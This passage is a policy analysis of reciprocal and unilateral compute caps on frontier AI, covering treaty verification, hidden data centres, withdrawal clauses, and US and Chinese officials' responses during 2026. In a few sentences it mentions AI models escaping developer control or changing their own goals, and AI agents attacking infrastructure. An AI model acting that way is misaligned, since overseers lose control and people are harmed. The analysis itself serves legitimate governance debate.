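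When a treaty limits companies, governments usually pass the law that enforces the limits after they join the treaty. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in 1998, a year after the United States ratified the convention, and amended the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting chemicals after the country ratified the Montreal Protocol. When the law comes second, companies face the limit only once their government has the other side's promise.

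A bill written before any treaty exists can make its cap conditional on the other country's. If Congress capped each company at one million H100-equivalents, starting when the president certified that China was enforcing a comparable cap, American companies would not be capped alone, but the bill would have to define "comparable" carefully. All Chinese firms together have about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's central estimate, so China could adopt the same number and probably no Chinese developer would have to give up any chips, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have to shrink.

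A ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules penalises outsiders, as the ozone treaty did, but the domestic limit still applies even if no other country responds. A unilateral cap would therefore remain unilateral if such a ban were added. China would be the hardest country to influence this way, since Washington already restricts its chip purchases and Beijing has discouraged companies from buying some of the chips Washington allows.

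A moratorium on new data centres, another idea in the American debate, would also differ from a per-entity cap, because companies could still add computing power by putting faster chips in existing buildings or renting capacity abroad. A company with many sites would keep its advantage over one about to build its first. If legislators wanted the moratorium to depend on other countries, they would have to decide whether a foreign government had to stop construction too or only adopt safety rules. A halt in construction would be easier to verify, since satellites can easily detect building work but can't show how good a country's safety rules are.

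### Whose chips they are

The draft by Scher and colleagues makes each government responsible for every large cluster on its territory, whoever owns it. An inspector who finds 20,000 unregistered chips in a warehouse has found a violation. Under a cap on each company, the inspector would also have to work out which company's total the chips count toward.

Suppose a company with a limit of one million H100-equivalents owns 300,000, rents 350,000 from one cloud provider and 300,000 from another, and controls an affiliate that has 100,000. Its total is 1.05 million, but neither provider could tell from its own records that the company is over its limit. Ansari expects that cloud providers could soon be ready to check who their customers are and who ultimately owns them. Adding up one customer's use across providers and countries is harder. A customer that one provider turns away can go to another,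 or split its work among several.

A developer could also evade a limit on training by splitting one run into many. Ansari cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND of BLOOM, a language model whose training took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. On paper, a developer could present that work as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. A cap would therefore need a shared register in which every provider reported its large customers under the same identifiers.

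How a cap treats rented chips also depends on the period it measures. A developer that rents 600,000 H100-equivalents for half the year and none for the rest averages 300,000. A cap on the yearly average would permit that burst, but a cap on the number in use at any moment might not. Inspectors should also count every company's chips on the same day, or two companies could lend each other the same chips for their inspections.

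A cap also needs to define affiliates. If it counts only majority-owned subsidiaries, a developer could avoid the limit by signing an exclusive contract with a nominally independent data-centre company. Assigning chips to whoever decides what they compute would close that gap, but inspectors would have to read the contracts.

State laboratories could undermine a reciprocal cap even if every company obeyed it. A government that capped its companies could move their researchers into a public institute with its own chips, so a deal between countries would need either a national total alongside the company limits or a clause treating state bodies as capped entities. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, while still requiring proof that nobody used them for banned work. Lighter monitoring would make those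 sites the natural place to cheat, and Scher and colleagues concede that the different treatment could also make the agreement look unfair.

### What current tools can show

Ansari rated 20 technical methods for monitoring or controlling compute, and the ones most useful for a treaty were generally the least ready. Cloud providers' billing records are available now. Software that distinguishes AI training from other work has reached 95% accuracy when operators cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Chips that count their own operations, and cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model, still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that the counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then chipmaking may be spread across more companies, which would make it harder for governments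 to require special chips.

A cap on holdings needs less of this technology, since inspectors mainly have to count chips. Scher and Thiergart also argue that physical access can often replace technical tools that aren't ready. They suggest, for example, connecting groups of, say, 128 chips by fast links but giving each group only a slow link to the outside. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, because text takes up little bandwidth, but they couldn't efficiently join a large training run. They think engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment.

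These methods work on chips that inspectors know about. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find unconcealed sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because they need large and distinctive cooling equipment. At 1,000, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 the whole site fits in a 12-metre container. If owners try to hide their sites, even ones of 10,000 to 100,000 can't be ruled out. The 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

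How much a hidden site matters depends on how high the limit on training runs is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) also proposes a limit, of 10^25 FLOP, and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) proposes one of 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how long a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would take to reach each limit, running at half its peak speed on 8-bit numbers.

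| Proposal | Training ceiling (FLOP) | Time for the hidden site to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 28 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 12 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 3.2 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 3.2 years |

A single undetected site could break the strictest limit in just over a day. The same site would put a company only 1% over a cap of one million H100-equivalents, but a cap that high would allow far more AI development than Scher and colleagues think is safe.

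Under the draft, a country must open a suspected hidden site within 24 hours once the council has called for a "challenge inspection". The council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own soil. The drafters modelled the clause on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. That rule wouldn't help a council of two, though the draft could exclude the suspected country from the vote. As written, each side would have to rely on its own intelligence services, which both are expected to use under the draft.

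### The risk of a sprint

A deal that stops training but leaves the chips in place could end in a sudden race. A country with a million H100-equivalents running at half their peak speed could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying the chips and the factories that make them would reduce this risk, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and relies on monitoring and the threat of enforcement to stop a rogue state. That seems more likely to work against a small state, because neither the United States nor China could threaten to bomb the other's data centres without serious risk.

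The commentary lists stronger safeguards that the draft leaves out. Countries could install shutdown switches in each other's clusters, or use chips that need several governments' approval to keep working. Both resemble the shared keys in other proposals. Countries could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if a member withdrew. This needs no new technology, but it would be very expensive for the United States, where most of the world's compute already is. The host would also gain leverage over both powers, and each power would worry about the theft of its models.

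A per-entity cap limits how far any one company could sprint, but it might not limit a national sprint, because the excess chips could go to other companies in the same country. If each of the five big American owners came down to one million H100-equivalents, together they would have about nine million to dispose of. If other American companies bought them, the country's capacity would be unchanged, and a government that abandoned the deal could requisition all of it. To limit a national sprint, the parties would also have to cap the national total or restrict the production of new chips.

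Plan A is more vulnerable to a sprint because compute keeps growing while the deal lasts. According to one reader in the LessWrong discussion, Plan A assumes the treaty will eventually fall apart and aims for research on controlling AI to get ahead before it does. If so, the plan's success depends on what the world has learned by then. Another commenter asked how a deal could stay stable once both governments knew of a very efficient way to build superintelligence and could each use it secretly. Counting chips wouldn't solve this problem, because the method might need few of them.

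### Whether governments would accept it

Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop AI development. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, and describe how an agreement might grow in stages. The two countries could begin by tracking chips and promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They could then tell each other where their data centres are, give notice of large training runs, and test inspection methods before accepting limits.

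The early stages would build trust, but neither side would give up any compute, so these stages would reveal little about whether either would accept a cap. The drafters also warn that delaying the limits would let hardware spread more widely and make secret state facilities more likely, which would leave inspectors with more to find once the limits started.

A common training ceiling below the current frontier would also affect the two countries differently. It would remove most of the benefit of having more chips for training, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Chinese negotiators could accept such a ceiling more easily than a percentage cut that preserved the gap. American negotiators would probably prefer the percentage cut, unless they thought the danger outweighed the lead.

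Other countries have their own reasons to object. Remote switches and licences built into chips would give great power to the few states that make them, above all the United States. Ansari thinks engineering alone can't resolve this kind of objection, though a system could require several governments to consent before anyone trained a large model. Ansari would also accept chips that a determined state could tamper with, as long as they revealed the tampering, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals. Under the draft agreement, only the council can adopt amendments, so countries outside it would live under rules they couldn't change. In return, they would get access to chips and protection from a danger they might not believe in.

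### Leaving a deal and ending it

A member may want to leave a treaty because it feels threatened, or all the members may want to lift the limits because AI has become safe enough. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* found that the arms and environmental treaties it surveyed provide mainly for departures and don't define success. A treaty with no exit clause is hard to leave lawfully. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members can withdraw from one if they intended to allow it or if the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental change that nobody foresaw can also justify leaving, and the paper suggests that an outsider's rapid progress in AI might qualify.

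The simplest way to lift the limits is to set an end date, and nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. But the date doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed. If developers expected no renewal, they would use the last years to prepare, and lobbying would concentrate on the final vote. Under a cap on chips, they could sign purchase contracts and build empty buildings with power connections, so that their compute jumped as soon as the cap expired. The cap might therefore also have to cover advance orders.

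A panel of experts could judge the danger more directly, though governments might reject its verdict or resent its power. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that would depend on a similar judgement, such as a record of solving AI alignment problems over several years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends a compromise in which the limits last for a fixed period while an organisation founded at the start works out the conditions for relaxing them. Members would then raise the limits in steps and could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

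The same paper proposes four months' notice for withdrawal, compared with 12 in the draft agreement. In its scenario, an outsider has obtained enough chips to match the members and begun to build. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that had to wait longer could fall behind. If an outsider's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would increase by about 36% during four months' notice and by 150% during a year's. The draft agreement sets a longer period to give the remaining members more time to investigate the one that is leaving.

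For a reciprocal cap between two rivals, it may matter more that one side's notice of withdrawal releases both on the same day, as it did for every member of the 1922 naval treaty. The side that gives notice could still gain by ordering its chips in advance, so the other side would need to see those orders too.

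## How US officials and legislators responded

A reciprocal cap would need the US president's agreement and, if it were a treaty, the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A unilateral cap on American companies would probably need an act of Congress. President Donald Trump opposes slowing AI down, and Congress has passed no law that would do so. But officials and legislators have mostly been responding to calls for a pause or a slowdown, and someone who rejects a pause might still accept a high cap on compute.

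### Trump and Vance on slowing down

In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. He was discussing an emergency pause, and he didn't say what he would favour if China paused too. His answer is consistent with being willing to stop if China does, as in an assurance game, and also with being unwilling to stop at all.

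Vance told the broadcaster Glenn Beck, in remarks published by TheBlaze, that the United States was probably 12 months, "maybe two years", ahead of China in hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent. He warned that if China caught up, the United States might never have an edge again. If the United States halved its speed and China kept to its own, China would catch up in two to four years on Vance's figures. The AI Futures Project estimates a lead of four to eight months, which would disappear in eight to 16 months at the same speeds. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, since Vance was describing resources and the group was describing what models can do. His warning is most plausible if AI soon starts to speed up AI research.

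Trump has rejected a slowdown more categorically. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He accepted that there could be guardrails but didn't name any. The next day he called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also phoned in to a conference where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was speaking, and told the audience that fears about AI were a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not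 yield to an AI slowdown*.

Trump and Vance disagree about how far the United States is ahead of China. On 22 September Trump told the United Nations that the United States was leading "by a lot", as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. Vance told Beck that nobody who claims a big lead should be believed. Trump's belief that the winner takes everything explains his refusal to slow down better than the size of the lead does, because if he is right about the lead, the country could slow down for a while and still be ahead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state must fear greater harm before it will pause when the winner's advantage is bigger.

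At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump extended his opposition to international rules, saying that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He also said that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). According to China's foreign ministry, he called for cooperation on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, but the ministry described no safety mechanism that he and Xi had agreed. He was rejecting global rules in general rather than a proposed compute cap.

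### Telling companies to stop on their own

Vance was more suspicious of the companies than of the technology. On 14 September he said it was odd that they were "begging the government to regulate them" and suggested that the request might be a Trojan horse. Later that week he compared Amodei and Altman to Victor Frankenstein and objected to a "one world governance structure" as the remedy. Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026) quotes his advice to them: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) reports that he still wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address the risks and keep the United States ahead of China.

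David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, likewise wrote that the easiest way for the companies not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. He accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer ones. He also argued that companies had a selfish reason to slow down, since they could face huge product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack.

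Both men were responding to Amodei's call for coordinated pacing, but they recommended unilateral restraint, which the companies say they can't sustain for long. The advice is also hard to reconcile with Trump's argument, because if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all took it, the American lead would shrink just as it would under a law.

Sacks's point about liability is the better argument, because the threat of a lawsuit could make each company careful without an official setting the pace. This works when a court can trace the damage to one developer and the developer can pay for it. Vance made a related point in an October interview with NBC News. According to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026), he feared that excessive regulation could protect developers from liability. He accepted that the risks were real but said the mood reminded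 him of the panic over COVID-19 and that the main responsibility lay with the developers.

### What the White House Accord covers

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It has four "layers of controls and audits", quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team will check that those controls work, an independent outside auditor will check them again, and a committee of independent directors will oversee the process.

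None of the four layers limits a company's compute or requires the company to report it. A signatory could double its chips every year without breaking any promise in the accord, and Nvidia, which sells those chips, gave up no business by signing.

The auditors could in principle count chips as well as test models. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. Reciprocal caps would need common counting rules, because two auditors could otherwise reach different totals for the same chips. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law.

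Vance presented the accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Trump called it self-policing (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

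The administration has nevertheless intervened against particular models. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said the Commerce Department had resorted to an export law to temporarily hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of their hacking ability, the Hungarian news site Mandiner reported. By Lieu's account, the government can already delay a release, but only one model at a time, and the developer can still use its chips for other projects.

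### Bills and what they would limit

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, at first sounded open to some limits. On 13 September he called for "some guardrails" and a single big meeting with industry leaders, provided that the United States kept its edge over China. Nine days later he said that a moratorium would forfeit that edge and that the companies could regulate themselves. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik International, relays his remarks from Reuters. It also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable but stressed staying ahead of China.

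Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted Congress to act "so that we can slow down". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, urged an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. He came closer than the others to proposing a reciprocal arrangement, though he didn't mention compute. Ten House members from both parties had also asked their leaders to speed up pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

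The proposals before Congress differ in what they would limit and when.

| Measure | What it would limit | When the limit would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Development of superintelligence and other advanced AI | Permanently for superintelligence; for the rest, until a new department has set rules |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez) | Building and upgrading data centres | Until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI |
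| S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Release of very large models outside a federal testing programme | When training takes more than 10^26 FLOP |
| Lieu's bill | How companies respond when something goes wrong | After an incident |
| Anthropic's draft | Release or use of a dangerous model | When the risk of a major disaster is imminent |

In none of them does the limit wait for China or any other country to accept one too.

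Senator Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled their bill on 23 September. It would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill does not cap compute, so companies could keep buying chips during the pause.

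The sponsors describe the scope of the ban in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies it to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, limits it to systems that exceed human performance in most domains. The summary's definition might cover AI that already exists. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might count as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks.

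The objection about China applies most strongly to the temporary pause, which would end only after Congress had created a Department of Artificial Intelligence and the department had written its rules. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so a longer pause would erase the US lead. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to seek such agreements with the State Department's help and would make export controls part of the effort, but the American pause would not be delayed for either.

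Sanders answered the objection by pointing out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and said that Americans could do the same again (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). The 1987 treaty eliminated a class of missiles on both sides and let each side inspect the other. Two years earlier, Gorbachev had stopped nuclear testing on his own, and Reagan had refused to follow. Sanders's example therefore supports the negotiation he wants more than the domestic pause in his bill.

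Sanders's earlier bill on data centres comes closer to a limit on compute, though it would freeze the growth of American capacity rather than set a cap for each entity. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it in March 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop new construction until Congress had legislated to protect the public from AI. It would also stop upgrades to existing centres, which would make it harder for companies to get round the freeze with faster chips.

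S. 2938, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses compute only to decide which models it covers. According to Congress Docket, it defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A company with a million H100s running at half their peak speed could perform that many operations in about 56 hours, or 28 if peak speed is measured with 8-bit numbers, and the bill would let it start another run of the same size immediately.

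Lieu's bill, from July 2026, would require companies to report incidents to the government and prepare a formal response, which could range from an initial slowdown to a complete stop. Anthropic's draft sets a much higher bar for government intervention. According to Mother Jones (2026), which cites Politico, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model's development or internal use. Under this draft, a company could keep adding compute at any speed until officials could show that such a disaster was imminent.

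### After the midterm elections

Democrats did well in the midterm elections of 3 November, which the progressive site Common Dreams called a landslide, but no law limiting AI has followed yet. On 30 November Casar replied to Amodei's outline for legislation by writing that "Laws are better" than blog posts, and repeated his call for a ban.

Any bill the present Congress hasn't passed will expire when it ends on 3 January 2027, so Casar, Lieu and the others will have to reintroduce theirs. Trump can veto whatever the next Congress passes until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. His administration's main step on compute in November was the export rule of 16 November, which limits the computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad but does not restrict the growth of American companies.

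### What pollsters have asked

An NBC News poll found that 70% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Mundo Now's *Trump Rejects Slowing AI Development Despite Growing Warnings* (2026). In a 2026 survey by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's energy institute, 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Legislators can't tell from either result whether voters would accept a slowdown that China didn't join. Someone worried about electricity bills might back a freeze on data centres regardless of their views on safety or China.

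Two older surveys asked people to choose between speed and caution. In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults in spring 2025, roughly 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible. The question didn't mention China. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, asked about a thousand Americans to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans chose the careful approach.

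The institute's question comes closer to the dilemma because it mentions being first. But it described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which made caution sound like a way to protect the country from its rivals. A better test would be to tell one group that only the United States would slow down, tell another that China would too, and compare their answers.

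### Objections that a reciprocal cap would answer

The most common objection, raised by Trump, Johnson and Bessent, is that slowing down gives China the lead. A reciprocal cap would answer this objection only if it preserved the gap between the two countries, because Trump wants the US to stay ahead. China would have little reason to accept that.

A second objection is that China would sign and then cheat. Officials have said less about this than one might expect. In 2025 Vance questioned whether China would pause at all. Inspections, which Khanna has called for, are the obvious way to address cheating, but an agreement on safety standards wouldn't necessarily let inspectors count chips.

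Sacks and Vance object to the government setting the pace of AI development, and a reciprocal cap would involve the government further. Exchanging an American cap for a Chinese one would require a law, an agency to enforce it and probably foreign inspectors in American data centres. Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he could easily describe such a deal as one, even though an agreement between two governments needn't create a world authority.

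China's participation also would not satisfy people who think the danger is exaggerated. If AI poses little risk, even a perfectly enforced joint cap would delay its benefits for almost no gain in safety. Trump has raised this objection along with those about China and global rules, so a credible Chinese offer would remove only one of his reasons for refusing.

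## How Chinese officials and developers responded

American officials' most common objection to slowing down is that it would hand China the lead, and a credible Chinese offer to slow down too would answer that objection. The Chinese foreign ministry's replies to the calls for slower AI development in September 2026 contained no such offer and were not about compute caps. Amodei made the most prominent of those calls in an essay in which he also asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China, so Chinese speakers often answered both requests at once.

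### Official replies to the slowdown calls

On 14 September, two days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a Reuters reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the call for a slowdown and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Guo replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* notes that he didn't comment directly on the slowdown proposals. His complaint fits the claim about China better than the call for a slowdown.

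A Bloomberg reporter asked Guo to elaborate the next day. According to Sina's repost of the ministry's answers, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against losing control of it. He added that individual countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution by themselves, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. This is the closest he came to a view on going first. He argued for acting together but didn't say whether that should include slowing down.

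Chinese regulators share some of Amodei's worries. On 14 September, an official standards body guided by the country's internet regulator published the third version of China's AI safety framework. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports that the framework describes AI as tending towards recursive self-improvement and warns that its speed and direction might exceed what people can anticipate and control. Guo described the framework as an updated list of risks with advice on technical and regulatory responses, and did not mention any limit on the pace of development.

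China's minister of state security wrote about AI that same weekend in a magazine run by the internet regulator. He complained that some countries were using national security as a pretext to restrict others' access to advanced technology, and he called AI a new arena of rivalry between the major powers, according to The Insider, a Russian outlet citing The Washington Post. He also wanted China to speed up work on a system for managing AI's security risks. Judging by past disarmament, leaders who see AI this way are unlikely to cap their country's compute unilaterally.

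None of these officials mentioned a limit on the compute of China's own developers. Chinese officials have supported international rules in more general terms for years. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects examples, including support for an international institution to govern AI within the UN framework and a call in July 2025 for a widely recognised framework for safety governance. MIRI, where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty, has an interest in finding such signals. A government can support an institution without accepting any limit on itself, as the United States and China both did when they signed the Bletchley Declaration.

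In July 2026 China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Russia and Brazil but not the United States, Britain or the European Union, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). As long as the United States stays out, the organisation can't produce a reciprocal cap between the United States and China, which together have most of the world's compute.

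### What the AI dialogue has produced

American and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During the visit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The White House gave a similar account but called the subject "super intelligence".

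The channel could help in a case like July's attack on Hugging Face. If AI agents from one country broke into another's infrastructure, the government of the country they came from could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text defines an incident and who would staff each end of the channel. Governments that adopted a reciprocal cap could use a similar channel to ask about a suspicious chip count, but they would first need to agree on a count.

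Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments' accounts of the meeting overlap only in part.

| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents, September | Agreed | Agreed |
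| Human control, November | Xi: AI should always remain under human control | Bessent: both leaders agreed that people should be involved in any military decision AI makes |
| "Minimum guardrails", November | Not in Xinhua's summary of the meeting | Trump: good to have, but not defined |
| Limits on compute | None reported | None reported |

According to Xinhua's summary, published in the state-run newspaper Global Times (2026), Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks. The sentence reporting this sets out an aim without a number, deadline or method of checking.

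The report of "minimum guardrails" rests on Trump's interview with NBC. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents it as an agreement between the two presidents, but the words it quotes are weaker. Trump said that both countries had a strong interest in the subject, that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", and that "we didn't get into the definition". The United States had not published its own account of the talks when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. Until one government publishes a text, the phrase is better evidence of Trump's attitude than of a Chinese commitment.

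Bessent was more specific about military decisions, telling CNBC that AI should not be allowed to launch major military operations without a person involved, and that competition between the two countries would not affect this understanding (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding would not slow AI development or limit anyone's chips.

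It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The two governments count their meetings loosely. In September, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they had just held their first AI dialogue, while Bloomberg still expected the first in mid-November. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to hold such talks, but called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

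### The containment argument

State media attacked the slowdown proposals more directly than the foreign ministry did. A 13 September editorial in Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The editorial claimed that he wanted to choke China's progress to widen the gap, and only then open conditional talks with Beijing about slowing down.

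China Daily, another state newspaper, compared the proposed coordination among American companies to a club whose members had written the rules before announcing the guest list. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since Amodei did propose that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. But he put that step last and wanted to keep the chip controls throughout. When Hughes asked Japan to scrap battleships in 1921, he offered to scrap thirty American ships in the same speech. Amodei asked China for restraint without offering it chips or a limit on American companies' chip purchases.

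Commentators in the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) then took the same line, arguing that the executives who want a slowdown and the officials who oppose one share the goal of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms industry analyst, said that no company would slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". His argument is close to the prisoner's dilemma, but it is too strong, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some training that summer, if only for weeks.

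The commentators' best evidence is the amount of computing power Anthropic is buying. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) lists what the company had recently agreed to buy: $35 billion of computing from Lambda, $45 billion from Nscale, about $1.25 billion a month from SpaceX and more than $100 billion over ten years from Amazon. As the two-developer game shows, a company can sign such contracts and still sincerely want everyone to slow down. But the contracts make its calls for a slowdown less credible, and a rival can't easily tell whether it would honour a joint limit or only wants its competitors to.

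Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, told Global Times that audits and safety tests would slow later entrants more than the leaders, who can absorb the cost. That objection would apply much less to a high cap on each developer's computing power, which would constrain the largest American developers first. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, feared that the leaders were turning a temporary lead into permanent barriers. Unlike a common ceiling, a freeze at each company's present holdings would create such barriers.

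These commentators all spoke to a state newspaper that had already taken a position, so their agreement is weak evidence of the range of opinion in China. Some were also open to cooperation. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, said that no country could handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies needed to coordinate. In its editorial, China Daily also called for China and the United States to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and welcomed the planned dialogue (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

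### Scholars and state advisers

Senior Chinese researchers discussed the question in more detail at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Two days earlier, Amodei and Altman had published their newer proposals for slowing AI development, which did not include a compute cap.

Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national committee that advises the government on AI, said that development came first and that China should not restrain its industry unnecessarily. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, he would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, an academic who heads an institute for AI development strategy, wanted the pace of development to depend on scientific evidence and market conditions rather than on appeals from powerful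 people with interests at stake. He compared AI to civil aviation, where regulators require safety standards and incident reports without stopping new designs.

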